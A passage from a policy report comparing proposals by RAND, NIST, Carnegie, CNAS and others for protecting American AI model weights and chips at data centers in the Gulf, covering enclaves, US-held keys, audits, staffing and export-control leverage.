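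Their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, supply chains and staff to a related project. For hardware, Guo and Tomlinson recommend chips that verify their own software at startup, and confidential computing, which hides data even from the data center's operator. They also mention limiting the rate of data into and out of some high-security sites, but give no figure. They present all of these as "possible solutions" rather than requirements.

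Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" at shared sites: customers want to keep their data private, developers want to protect their weights, and the operator has to guard against malicious customers. At a foreign site, the host government may back the operator or be one of the customers.

The draft is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) warns that it may become mandatory. Federal contracts already require companies to follow other NIST publications that began as guidance, and the BIS annex did the same with NIST 800-53. If NIST finishes SP 800-239, officials could attach it to an export license instead of writing their own requirements.

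### When the host may be the thief

None of these documents deals adequately with a host government that wants the weights, though RAND comes closest. Most of its analysis assumes that a foreign state is trying to steal the weights secretly from outside, but it also warns that companies will find protection "significantly harder" in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. A data center rated SL4 in Virginia would therefore be less secure if the same equipment were in such a country.

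Before the 2025 rules, Transformer, an AI news publication, reported a similar concern from Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project. Pilz said it would be much easier for China to steal models trained abroad, partly because the United States is less able to investigate and prevent theft there.

Many of the controls depend on the surroundings as much as on the equipment:

| What the control assumes | Example | What changes abroad |
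|---|---|---|
| American law enforcement | RAND's SL4 staff can report a suspicious executive to the FBI | The FBI has no police powers in the host state |
| American-style vetting | The SL5 Standard's private clearance form | Records and references may be under the host government's control |
| A friendly landlord | Guards, alarms, power and protected cables | Local authorities can order their way in or cut the power |
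| Free movement of equipment | Encrypted drives for large transfers | Customs officers can hold the drives |
| Independent investors | RAND's SL4 vetting of anyone with influence over the developer | The host state may be financing the project |

The staffing problem is partly due to unfinished work. The SL5 Task Force lists equivalent screening for non-US citizens and foreign offices as an open question. It is also unsure how much staff monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow. A company could send vetted Americans to the Gulf, but the host government would still control their visas and could detain or pressure them.

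A cap on outgoing data also loses much of its value if someone takes control of the building, because they could remove the device that enforces it or, as with the BIS limit, carry out the drives. Guards who could resist a burglar are unlikely to resist the local police. RAND lists military takeover among its 38 attack methods, but none of the measures in its security summary would keep an army out.

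The protections built into the chips and the encryption are the ones that could survive a hostile host government. A stolen drive is useless without the key. A chip that erases its secrets when it detects tampering works no matter who owns the building, and attestation lets a developer check the machine from another country before sending anything to it. But current hardware is weak in this area. A host government would have physical access to the chips, along with time and laboratory equipment, and both RAND in 2024 and the SL5 Task Force in 2026 found that commercial confidential computing did not protect against physical attacks.

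A host government also has reasons not to steal. Theft would put future chip shipments at risk and could end the partnership that brought the data center there. RAND's feasibility scores account for willingness as well as skill, but only for attackers in general, so a developer would have to make its own judgment about Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. That judgment could change after the data center is built.

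### Grades, and the missing minimum

The table grades the four documents on the five conditions. RAND can get no higher than "suggested" because it presents its measures as information for security teams, not as rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's grades apply to its near-term recommendations.

| Condition | RAND | SL5 Standard | Foundation for American Innovation | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
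| Weight security level | Suggested: five levels to choose from | Required: SL5 for models the developer designates | Suggested: NIST's strictest controls, no RAND level | Silent |
| Enclaves | Suggested from SL4 | Required | Silent | Suggested |
| US-held keys | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Audit rights | Suggested: outside testing from SL2 | Silent: the company certifies its own building | Silent | Suggested: records ready for audit, no right of entry |
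| Staffing rules | Suggested: background checks from SL3 | Required: five levels of vetting, no rule on nationality | Silent | Silent: left to a related project |

None of the four documents covers US-held keys. RAND and the SL5 Task Force have detailed rules for storing keys, but these concern hardware and the people who may use it, not countries. RAND's SL4 design keeps the key only inside the protected hardware, so at a foreign site the key would be abroad. The documents are also weak on government audits. Outside testers hired by a developer can find security holes, but they do not give BIS a way to count chips.

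None of the four sets a minimum level for hosting weights abroad. RAND says its levels do not in themselves imply what security a developer needs, and the SL5 Task Force lets each developer decide which models require SL5. If a government simply wrote "SL4" into a license, an operator and an inspector could disagree about whether a site had passed, because RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

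*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, proposes that NIST fill part of this gap with voluntary standards. The standards would have three levels based on RAND's scale, with the upper two matching SL4 and SL5. The US government would still have to decide which level a foreign site must reach, and how much stricter to be when the host government is a possible attacker.

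## Proposals to keep weights encrypted and the keys in American hands

A government that seizes a data center cannot use the encrypted weights stored there if the key is kept in the United States. Engineers have published detailed designs for this arrangement, and American companies already sell parts of it. But none of the think tanks and companies discussed here makes American-held keys a condition of hosting a model abroad, and those that mention enclaves mostly treat them as optional.

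### What the proposals ask for

The most direct request came in *American AI Exports Program Comments* (Jang 2025), a submission to the Commerce Department almost entirely about confidential computing. Elsie Jang is a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University. The department had asked the public how to run the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered created in July 2025 to promote packages of American chips, models and software to other countries.

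Her main recommendation is that Commerce "should consider" enclaves "as a factor" when it evaluates a package. The enclave would have to cover the GPU or other AI chip, because if it covers only the main processor, the weights are readable on the chip that does most of the computation. She does not propose rejecting packages without enclaves, and she does not say who should hold the keys. She also asks for a technical standard, since NIST's guidance on enclaves predates the first GPUs that had them. NIST has since addressed the subject in its July 2026 draft.

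The Institute for Progress (IFP), answering the same questionnaire, suggested enclaves mainly to reassure foreign customers that an American cloud company cannot read their data. CNAS (2026) has the same aim. Only one of IFP's ideas uses enclaves to protect American weights, by letting a foreign government test a closed model on its own premises without being able to copy it. IFP also wants exporters to protect frontier weights abroad, but its proposed guardrails, which include BIS audits and FedRAMP High for risky destinations, do not include enclaves or American-held keys.

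AI companies have written more about the technology than about where it should be mandatory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a design paper for any developer that does not trust the company running its machines. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, according to Just Security. In a security statement for its partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI promises "hardware-backed security" and "strong cryptographic safeguards". These could include enclaves and American-held keys, but the company commits to neither. It makes a firmer promise that nobody will get access to its models or systems without its direct approval. It also says that some models may be too risky for certain locations, and that it will assess the risk before each deployment.

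The table grades these proposals, with OpenAI's May 2024 post on secure infrastructure in a separate column from its later statement on foreign partnerships.

| Condition | Jang | IFP | OpenAI, 2024 post | OpenAI, foreign partnerships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security level | Silent | Suggested: FedRAMP High for risky destinations | Silent | Silent |
| Enclaves | Suggested: a factor in choosing packages | Suggested: for customers' privacy and model tests | Suggested | Silent: "hardware-backed security" only |
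| US-held keys | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Audit rights | Silent | Suggested: checks by BIS | Required: audits against security standards, no government right of entry | Silent |
| Staffing rules | Silent | Suggested: a personnel security plan | Suggested: two-person rules | Required: OpenAI approves everyone with access |

### OpenAI's 2024 request and the chips since

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) begins by explaining why model weights are hard to protect. Weights are useful mainly on machines that answer questions from the internet, so a developer cannot keep them offline as one could a valuable cryptographic key.

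OpenAI asked for GPUs with three properties:

- A GPU can prove that it is genuine and that nobody has altered it.
- The weights stay encrypted until they are loaded onto the GPU.
- Each GPU has its own cryptographic identity, so a developer can encrypt weights for particular chips and a customer can encrypt a question for the chips that will answer it.

The third would be the most useful at a foreign site, because a developer could prepare a copy of its model that worked only on the chips in one hall in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI did not discuss foreign sites, though, and wrote only that the chips should belong to "authorized parties".

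Trusted chips were the first of six measures OpenAI proposed. The others were stronger isolation of networks and customers, better physical security, audits designed for AI, the use of AI for defense, and research into how these protections might fail. OpenAI called confidential computing on GPUs "still nascent" and expected it to have flaws because older versions on ordinary processors did.

Nvidia has built most of what OpenAI described. Its H100 was the first GPU with an enclave, and the feature became generally available in 2024. The next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts traffic between GPUs that share a large model, according to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Nvidia has also published a design for running a closed model on a customer's premises, under which it says the developer "retains exclusive control of model weights". The AI company Cohere sells a service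 that runs its models in enclaves and uses an Intel service to check the enclaves, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

Other AI chips have weaker enclave support or none. In May 2024, Google DeepMind listed enclaves on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, among the protections for its most dangerous future models. Seventeen months later, a Google representative at an industry workshop confirmed to Jang that TPUs still did not have them. From public documents, Jang concluded that Amazon's AI chips did not have them either, and that AMD's relied on an enclave in the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call that approach a fallback that is "not airtight".

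IFP's statement that the technology is "widely available" on modern AI chips is therefore true mainly of Nvidia's chips. If Washington had required enclaves on the AI chip itself when Jang did her survey, it would in effect have required Nvidia hardware. Developers that use several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does, would have had to run their protected models only on Nvidia's. OpenAI is now developing its own chip, which it planned to start deploying by the end of 2026. It has also advertised for an architect to align hardware with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements".

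### One model in Abu Dhabi

Suppose an American company has trained a model in Texas and wants to serve customers from Abu Dhabi, on machines that another company operates. The steps below follow Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, and Nvidia's *Architecture Summary* describes much the same sequence.

1. The company encrypts the weights in the United States. It then encrypts the key to the weights with a second key, which never leaves a key server in Virginia.
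2. It sends the encrypted weights and the encrypted key to Abu Dhabi, where they can sit on ordinary disks. Someone who copies the disks gets files that they cannot read.
3. The operator starts the enclave. As the software loads, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it, a number that changes if anyone alters the code.
4. The hardware puts the fingerprints in an attestation report and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. The report also includes a public key that the enclave has just created for this exchange.
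5. The enclave sends the report and the encrypted key to Virginia. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list that the company has approved.
6. If everything matches, the server decrypts the key to the weights, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The operator's computers relay the message but cannot open it, because the matching private key exists only inside the enclave.
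7. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the model starts answering questions.

If a check fails at step 5, the server does not release the key and the weights stay encrypted. The check may fail because of a hostile change to the software or a harmless update that nobody added to the approved list. The company and the operator therefore have to agree on updates in advance. The company must also remove old versions from the list when someone finds a flaw in them, or an attacker could start a vulnerable version and still get the key.

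Keeping the keys in the United States would add little delay for a data center abroad. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so sending one from Virginia to Abu Dhabi takes little time. This happens when a machine loads the model, not each time a customer asks a question.

Both companies need to trust the program inside the enclave, since it handles the weights and may handle customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting both companies that rely on the program read its source code. Each can then build the program separately and check that the two builds are identical, so neither has to rely on the other's version.

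An ordinary attestation report identifies a server's hardware and software but not its location. A server moved from a guarded hall to a government laboratory could still produce a valid report. The company would need inspections, an inventory or a separate location check to detect the move.

### Where the key server should be

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key server, and only one puts the keys on a machine the developer controls.

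| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Easiest to set up, and may already recognize enclaves | The provider, or an intruder in the developer's account, could change the release rules |
| A machine belonging to the developer | The provider cannot change the rules | The developer must build it well and secure the connection |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the protected hardware | Difficult to build, and the key is at the foreign site |

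The security of the first option depends heavily on the provider. If G42 ran both the cloud and the key service, the weights would be encrypted, but a company close to the Emirati state would control the key. An American provider would be safer, particularly if it kept the key service in the United States.

RAND's SL4 requires the third option, which conflicts with keeping the keys in American hands. RAND's rule protects against theft from a key server, which would be a very attractive target. But a key server in Virginia would let an American company refuse keys to a site it no longer trusts. A license that simply listed both conditions would contradict itself, so officials would have to choose one or specify a design that combines them.

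"American-held" is also ambiguous. In Nvidia's design, a key-release authority keeps the approved list, applies the release rules and records each decision. The authority could be the developer, a contractor or a government office, in any country. To be enforceable, a license condition would have to name the authority, specify where its servers and staff must be, and list the failures that require it to withhold the keys. It would also have to specify whether the US government could order the keys withheld when every technical check had passed, for example after a coup.

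American-held keys would help most against the legal pressure on companies that Brookings warns about. If the approved list and the keys are in Virginia, staff in Abu Dhabi cannot obey an order to decrypt the weights. The Emirati government would have to pressure the parent company in the United States, where it has no police powers.

### What the host can still see and do

The operator still controls the electricity and the network. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that the operator can turn off the machines, block their connections or refuse to start the enclave. A host government that controlled the operator could therefore stop the service at any time, but it could not take the model.

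From outside the enclave, the operator would also know how many machines were running and could measure how much data went in and out. Jang notes that some technical metadata stays readable on the H100, and that the timing of data transfers can reveal information.

The cloud provider hosting the model can read customers' questions if it decrypts them. In the simpler arrangement, it does so before passing each question to the enclave. In the stricter one, only the enclave can decrypt the questions. Both arrangements protect the weights equally well, so a condition that covered only the weights could still let the provider read customers' questions.

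If someone cuts the link to Virginia, the model keeps running on machines that have already received the key, because they hold the weights in protected memory. A machine that restarts cannot decrypt its copy until the link is restored. Capacity would therefore fall as machines failed or needed maintenance, and a power cut across the site would stop the service.

For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline by default and connecting it only when an enclave needs to load the weights. This gives an intruder much less time to misuse the server. They also recommend logging every decryption so that the developer can trace improper ones.

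If soldiers entered the building, the American key holders could refuse to issue new keys, but that would not stop the machines already running. A developer could program the enclave to request permission again every few hours and erase the weights if it got no answer. But then a damaged undersea cable would also shut down the service, and the host could cause the same shutdown by blocking the network. A longer interval between requests would protect customers from outages but let a seized site use the model for longer. None of the proposals suggests an interval.

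OpenAI's 2024 post raises the possibility of remote "kill switches" that isolate a data center or wipe its data after a suspected break-in. A remote command needs a working connection, which an intruder may cut first. OpenAI also mentions tamper-evident systems that would do the same. If these worked without instructions from outside, they would protect better against a hostile takeover than remote switches.

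### When the attacker has the hardware

Enclaves are much better at keeping out remote administrators than people who can open the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published an attack called TEE.fail. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that it defeated the latest enclaves from all three major chipmakers. The attack was cheap and simple, but it required physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. Similar attacks a month earlier had worked only on older types of memory.

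The company that operates a data center already has both kinds of access, and a government that controls the company can get them too. A burglar would struggle to get both.

Intel and Nvidia do not promise protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. Nvidia also excludes leaks through side channels (indirect signals such as timing) and a corrupt or compromised administrator at the key-release authority. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to address.

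Six weeks after the TEE.fail announcement, Jang told Commerce that enclaves can protect weights even when local operators or governments have physical access. The evidence does not support that claim for the products then on sale. Her longer explainer is more careful, citing RAND's finding that GPU enclaves lacked physical protection and advising officials to ask how thoroughly outsiders have tested them.

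Keeping the keys in the United States protects stored copies of the weights well, but copies in use are only as secure as the chips and the building. The server in Virginia can check only the attestation report, so if an attacker can make a compromised machine produce a convincing report, the server will release the key. Even when the report is accurate, releasing the key puts it and the decrypted weights inside hardware that the host can reach.

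This has consequences for three of the other protections at a site.

The server rooms need protection from the landlord as well as from outsiders. G42, as landlord, could supply the land, electricity and cooling while an American company controlled the rooms' locks, cameras and entry records. OpenAI's list of physical measures, which would make secret tampering harder, includes constant monitoring, a ban on carrying storage devices in or out, and rules that require two people to be present.

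The SL5 Standard's *Security Architecture Overview* calls for tamper protection wherever a chip holds unencrypted data during calculations, a feature that takes years to develop. No tamper-resistant GPU is on sale, so a license issued today could not require one, but it could require seals, sensors and regular inspections of the servers.

If the enclaves work, remote administrators no longer need to be trusted with the weights. The technicians who replace broken parts must still be trusted because they handle the machines every day. Vetting can therefore concentrate on a smaller group, which also includes some people in the United States, since whoever edits the list of approved software in Virginia can decide which software gets the key.

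RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead proposes a building designed from the start to run trained models at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, uses one-way data links, and relies on mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. RAND says developers could build such sites now with proven technology. But the software is fixed, connections are limited and few people may enter, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An ordinary commercial service in the Gulf would still have to rely on commercial enclaves and on whoever guards the servers.

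## Carnegie's tests for a good chip deal

On May 16, 2025, the day after the Abu Dhabi campus announcement, two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025). They expected governments to keep many of the terms secret, so their checklist uses four indicators that reporters, members of Congress or officials might still learn about: the number of chips, the companies receiving them, the security measures, and what the United States gets in return.

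### How many chips are too many

Most of their figures are in H100 equivalents, which express a chip's performance as a multiple of the Nvidia H100's. The newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

The Carnegie paper considered tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk, if the main goal is to keep development of the most advanced AI in the United States. Humain's first order of 18,000 chips falls in this range, as do the 35,000 that the Commerce Department approved for G42 six months later. That many chips can still do harm, since El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, runs advanced nuclear simulations on 44,000. But customers in many countries can already use clusters of this size over the internet, so the paper doubted that a ban on selling the chips would be practical.

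According to the Carnegie paper, Saudi or Emirati companies would be on track to build data centers as large as those of the leading American developers if they acquired more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents within two years. The paper does not explain how this threshold was derived. It is twice the size of the world's largest AI data center at the time, and somewhat above the 320,000 that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed one foreign company by 2027.

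A deal giving a single company more than 1 million chips by 2027, as the reported G42 deal would have, could be enough for the world's largest AI training cluster. But G42 would have had competition from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was planning a site with up to 1 million GB200s, or about 2.5 million H100 equivalents.

The checklist doesn't classify deals between the tens of thousands and 400,000 as good or bad, although the AI Diffusion Rule's cap was in that range. It also matters whether a deal's quota is measured in chips or computing power. G42's reported share was 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. If they were all GB200s, G42 would pass 400,000 H100 equivalents in the second year and reach 1 million at the end of the fourth. With faster chips, it would reach those totals sooner without exceeding its quota.

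Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy added that chips alone do not produce a competitive model, and that many of the countries buying them are short of skilled people.

### How the thresholds have aged

The thresholds quickly became outdated. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, finds that the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

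| Threshold (H100 equivalents) | Compared with the largest site in May 2025 | When a single site passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 320,000 (AI Diffusion Rule cap for 2027) | 1.6 times | Between June and October 2025 |
| 400,000 | 2 times | Between October and December 2025 |
| 1 million | 5 times | Projected for July 2026 |

A Gulf company that reached 400,000 in May 2027 would have about as much computing power as the largest single American site had 18 months earlier. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected the AI Diffusion Rule's cap to leave foreign companies about 12 months behind by 2027. By Epoch AI's figures, a company at the cap would be well over a year behind at the start of 2027 and more than two years behind by the end of it.

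The 1 million mark, the checklist's highest threshold, is now even further from its original meaning. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the Abu Dhabi site will have about 253,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 and just over 2 million, twice the threshold, in early 2028. Yet Epoch AI expects two other sites to have about 3.5 million or more by then. The 2028 projection is uncertain because the latest satellite image behind it dates from November 2025, before the Iranian attacks.

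So the 2025 thresholds now look strict, at least for keeping the United States ahead. They have not loosened for other purposes, because a cluster that can model nuclear weapons or run a surveillance system stays just as capable when the United States builds a bigger one. And 400,000 is still a nontrivial amount, equal to a little under 3 percent of the world total in January 2026. That total was just over 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

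An updated checklist could set the limit as a share of the largest American site, or as a number of months behind it. Officials would then have to measure the leading sites regularly, but they would not need to rewrite the limit every year.

### Why they want American owners

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would rather see several competing buyers than one state-backed company. A host government that wanted to pool all the chips to train one enormous model would then have to nationalize several data centers and combine them, which would be difficult. Some risk would remain, so they also want a limit on the total number of chips.

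If a few companies are going to receive very large shipments, the Carnegie paper favors subsidiaries of big American companies, or joint ventures with them. It argues that if chips go missing or someone uses them to spy on Americans, US officials have more ways to respond when an American company is "ultimately on the hook" than when a Gulf company has sole control.

The Carnegie paper acknowledges that American ownership leaves some problems unsolved. Cloud companies have limited knowledge of what customers do with rented chips. It may also remain unclear which country has final authority over the AI systems in the data center.

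Stargate UAE does poorly on this test. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, which makes the American company the tenant. Just Security raised concerns about a similar arrangement in 2025. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE now plans smaller, hardened sites. These would be harder to combine into one cluster, but they would not by themselves change who owns the chips.

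G42 may also become majority US-owned, as Emirati officials have reportedly promised. That could satisfy the checklist's wording, but the reasoning behind the checklist would apply only if the new owners controlled the company. Owning most of the shares does not guarantee control if the Emirati side keeps the right to appoint the managers.

### Five security measures

According to the checklist, strong protections "could include" the following:

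1. Companies that receive large quantities of chips cut any financial or ownership ties to China, Russia and other US adversaries, and remove technology that comes from those countries. A Chinese investment firm could not own part of the operator, for example, and the site could not use networking equipment from Huawei or ZTE.
2. Large data centers that develop or run advanced AI models follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI systems securely. They also meet a standard equivalent to the one the federal government uses for contractors that handle unclassified data.
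3. The deal restricts Chinese customers from using the chips remotely to train advanced AI models, or for military or intelligence purposes.
4. Companies get permission from the US government before they re-export chips or transfer them to anyone else.
5. Companies report regularly to the US government on where the chips are and how they protect them, and they cooperate with American law enforcement if it investigates a possible violation.

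Most of the checklist resembles the BIS annex of January 2025, but it is stricter on ownership. BIS required operators to report small Chinese shareholdings, while Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would end them.

The checklist is narrower on cybersecurity because it covers only large sites with advanced models. A data center that runs software for banks would avoid the costs that Oracle's Glueck complained about. But the checklist does not name the contractor standard. FedRAMP High, which BIS chose, would fit the description, and so would weaker federal standards. An operator would need to know which one applied before designing the building.

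Carnegie's tests deliberately stop short of barring all Chinese customers, on the grounds that the United States benefits when Chinese companies depend on foreign cloud services and that a complete ban could split the internet further. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access also focuses on training. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters must now check whether customers are directly or indirectly owned from embargoed countries.

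Requiring permission for re-exports adds little where a license is already needed, since US export law also covers later transfers. The requirement would matter more as a written promise from a company that no longer needs a license.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy are much firmer about enforcement than about the five measures. They say the US government "shouldn't make a deal unless" the host country will reliably supply the information Washington needs to detect a breach and continuing leverage to reduce or end chip supplies afterward. A deal that met both conditions could still pass their test without one of the five measures. They also want legal guarantees from the host government and "robust verification measures", but they do not say whether verification means surprise inspections, serial numbers or software that reports a chip's location.

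### Would a cut-off work?

Carnegie calls the threat to refuse future export licenses the US government's strongest tool for ensuring compliance, because AI chips last only three to five years and a buyer that broke the terms would gradually lose its data center without replacements.

AI chips probably last longer than three years. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces a popular claim about three-year lifespans to an anonymous Google engineer, quoted by a pseudonymous investor. As contrary evidence, he cites a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95 percent of its best-cooled GPUs were still working after three years. After six years, the survival rate ranged from 60 percent to 90 percent or more, depending on where in the cabinet the GPUs were. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never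 retired a server with A100s, a chip that dates from 2020. Goedecke acknowledges that today's chips use more power than Titan's and may wear out sooner.

Chips lose their commercial value faster than they break. The price of renting an H100 fell from over $8 an hour to around $2.50, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). Companies also replace working chips because new ones do more with the same electricity. Goedecke's example is Nvidia's B100, which reportedly uses twice the power of an A100 but does five times the work.

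But that is a reason to retire old chips only if new ones are available. A data center that could not buy replacements would have a strong reason to keep its old chips running, especially in the Gulf, where energy is cheap. Older chips are also good enough for much of the work of answering users' queries. Analysts at Alpine Macro say that operators can often make up for older hardware by using more of it, and that newer software can make a five-year-old A100 two to three times faster than it was at first (Fortune, 2025).

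A cut-off would hurt a host much sooner if it wanted to train the most advanced models. Suppose a Gulf company owned the world's largest AI data center on the day Washington stopped issuing licenses. If the size of the largest data center kept doubling every seven months, the company's site would be a quarter of the size of the largest after 14 months and about 3 percent after three years, even if every chip still worked.

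The threat also depends on the buyer having no other supplier. In 2025 China was not a realistic alternative. Just Security noted that the first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips. It cited estimates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would make about 400,000 Huawei AI chips that year, probably fewer than China needed. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought American leverage was probably greater than it would be for years to come. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned in October 2025 that China's progress in chips and cloud services might be reducing the time left to form strong partnerships in the Gulf.

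Washington might also hesitate to carry out the threat because doing so would hurt American companies. Nvidia would lose sales, and the reported Emirati quota would give American companies four-fifths of the chips. Officials could withhold just G42's share, but that would also hurt OpenAI where it uses chips that G42 owns.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the July 2026 rule replaced licensing with approval of named companies, so Washington currently has no G42 license to refuse. It would instead have to withdraw that approval or let it lapse. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) criticizes the change, partly because the conditions in earlier licenses no longer apply.

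A cut-off is therefore a serious threat to a host that wants to develop frontier models, but a weak one to a host that mainly wants to run existing models. In either case it would take months or years to have an effect, and it would not recover stolen weights or shut down a site that soldiers had taken over. American-held keys would work faster, but the checklist does not include them.

### Concessions and Chinese investment

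Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also judge a deal by what the other government gives up. They would generally ask partners to write controls on technology exports to China into law and to limit investment to and from China. For the Gulf states, they make restricting investment in China's AI and chip industries a high priority. Gulf state funds have billions of dollars to spend, and American investors already face limits on investing in the same Chinese companies. In India and Southeast Asia, where smuggling is a bigger problem, they would focus on enforcing export controls better.

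Carnegie's long list of possible extra concessions includes an end to joint military exercises with China, restrictions on Huawei in Gulf 5G networks, support for American positions at the United Nations, and lower tariffs. Carnegie recognizes that linking so many issues has drawbacks as well as benefits. For example, a threat to withhold chips over a security breach becomes less convincing if Washington also makes it over UN votes and tariffs. Carnegie is skeptical of promises to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States, because such totals often include projects already underway.

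In Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*, published in July 2025, Marianne Lu and Nick Shafer put even more emphasis on money and Chinese technology. They agreed that companies receiving chips should face clear conditions, but they thought the debate about diversion was obscuring an opportunity to bring the Gulf states closer to the American technology industry.

Carnegie's best evidence concerns G42, which gave up its holdings in ByteDance and other Chinese companies in 2024. This helped clear the way for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. The holdings went to a new investment vehicle controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42. Carnegie's first security measure requires only the chip recipient to cut its Chinese ties, so G42 could comply while the adviser kept the investments. Restricting the government's own investments would close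 this gap.

Lu and Shafer also want Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud services with American ones. The Emirati government platform TAMM runs on Tencent Cloud, and Huawei Cloud is helping the Saudi government build a data platform in Riyadh. Switching would reduce Chinese companies' role in running government systems, but it would do little to protect the chips or weights in a separate data center.

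They are more hopeful than Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy about Gulf money. They suggest that Gulf investors match American AI investment in the region with funding for sites in the United States. They also want Gulf capital to pay for American cloud infrastructure in poorer countries, as Microsoft and G42 have planned in Kenya.

### A partial endorsement

The American Security Project's *The United States' Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* drew on Carnegie's checklist after Washington had begun approving chip sales to the Gulf. It criticized the security and reporting terms as still unclear and urged BIS to spell them out. It said the requirements "could follow" Carnegie's and singled out American cybersecurity standards, reporting on security measures, and closing loopholes in export controls. It did not repeat Carnegie's condition that Washington must be able to cut off supply.

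The American Security Project's main addition concerns enforcement staff at BIS, which had layoffs in 2025 and lost $20 million from its budget. The group wants Congress to approve all or most of a requested increase from $171 million to $303 million for the 2026 fiscal year. Limited staffing is a practical weakness in Carnegie's approach, which relies on BIS staff to read the host country's reports and notice when a shipment is missing.

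The table compares the three proposals on the five conditions.

| Condition | Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy | American Security Project | Lawfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security level | Suggested: NSA guidance and a federal contractor standard, no RAND level | Suggested: US cybersecurity standards | Silent |
| Enclaves | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| US-held keys | Silent | Silent | Silent |
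| Audit rights | Required: verification in general terms, no stated right of entry | Suggested: reporting, no right of entry | Silent |
| Staffing rules | Silent | Silent | Silent |

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's checklist gets a grade for weight security because its cybersecurity measure covers sites that run advanced models, although it never mentions model weights. It also doesn't restrict who may work at a site. An operator could cut its Chinese ties, send its reports on time and still let unscreened technicians handle the servers.

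## CNAS and Brookings: conditions that depend on the country and the work done there

Carnegie's checklist sets mostly the same tests for every country that buys American chips. Two months later, Janet Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) proposed terms that depend on how much the United States trusts the host country. Egan is a senior fellow at CNAS and used to work on security policy in the Australian prime minister's department.

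She wants the United States to keep the largest AI data centers at home or with its closest allies, while American companies sell other partners "subfrontier" computing power, meaning less than developers need to train the most advanced models. Unlike Carnegie's researchers, she does not express this limit as a number of chips, so officials would have to decide whether a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi qualifies as subfrontier.

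### Safeguards for the Gulf, India and Brazil

The security terms of the UAE deal were unpublished when Egan wrote. To protect the American lead in AI, she says, they will need to include:

- cybersecurity and physical security standards strong enough to protect the AI intellectual property stored at the sites
- know-your-customer checks that keep unauthorized users from renting the chips through the cloud
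- technical and other measures to keep chips and equipment from reaching China.

Egan says the security requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule, which Commerce had stopped enforcing by the time she wrote, can serve as a baseline. She does not write standards of her own. Using the rule's requirements would bring back FedRAMP High and staff vetting but not enclaves or American-held keys. A Gulf deal would therefore need additions to protect model weights from the host government, and Egan does not propose any.

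Egan draws on the rule but also criticizes it. She thinks its goals were sound but that Washington imposed it too broadly and without consulting its partners. Poland's deputy prime minister, for example, called his country's exclusion from the top group "incomprehensible". Egan proposes that American officials first negotiate with each country separately and later take common standards for data center security to bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization. Common standards would make it harder for adversaries to exploit the country with the weakest rules. She acknowledges that these international bodies are slow.

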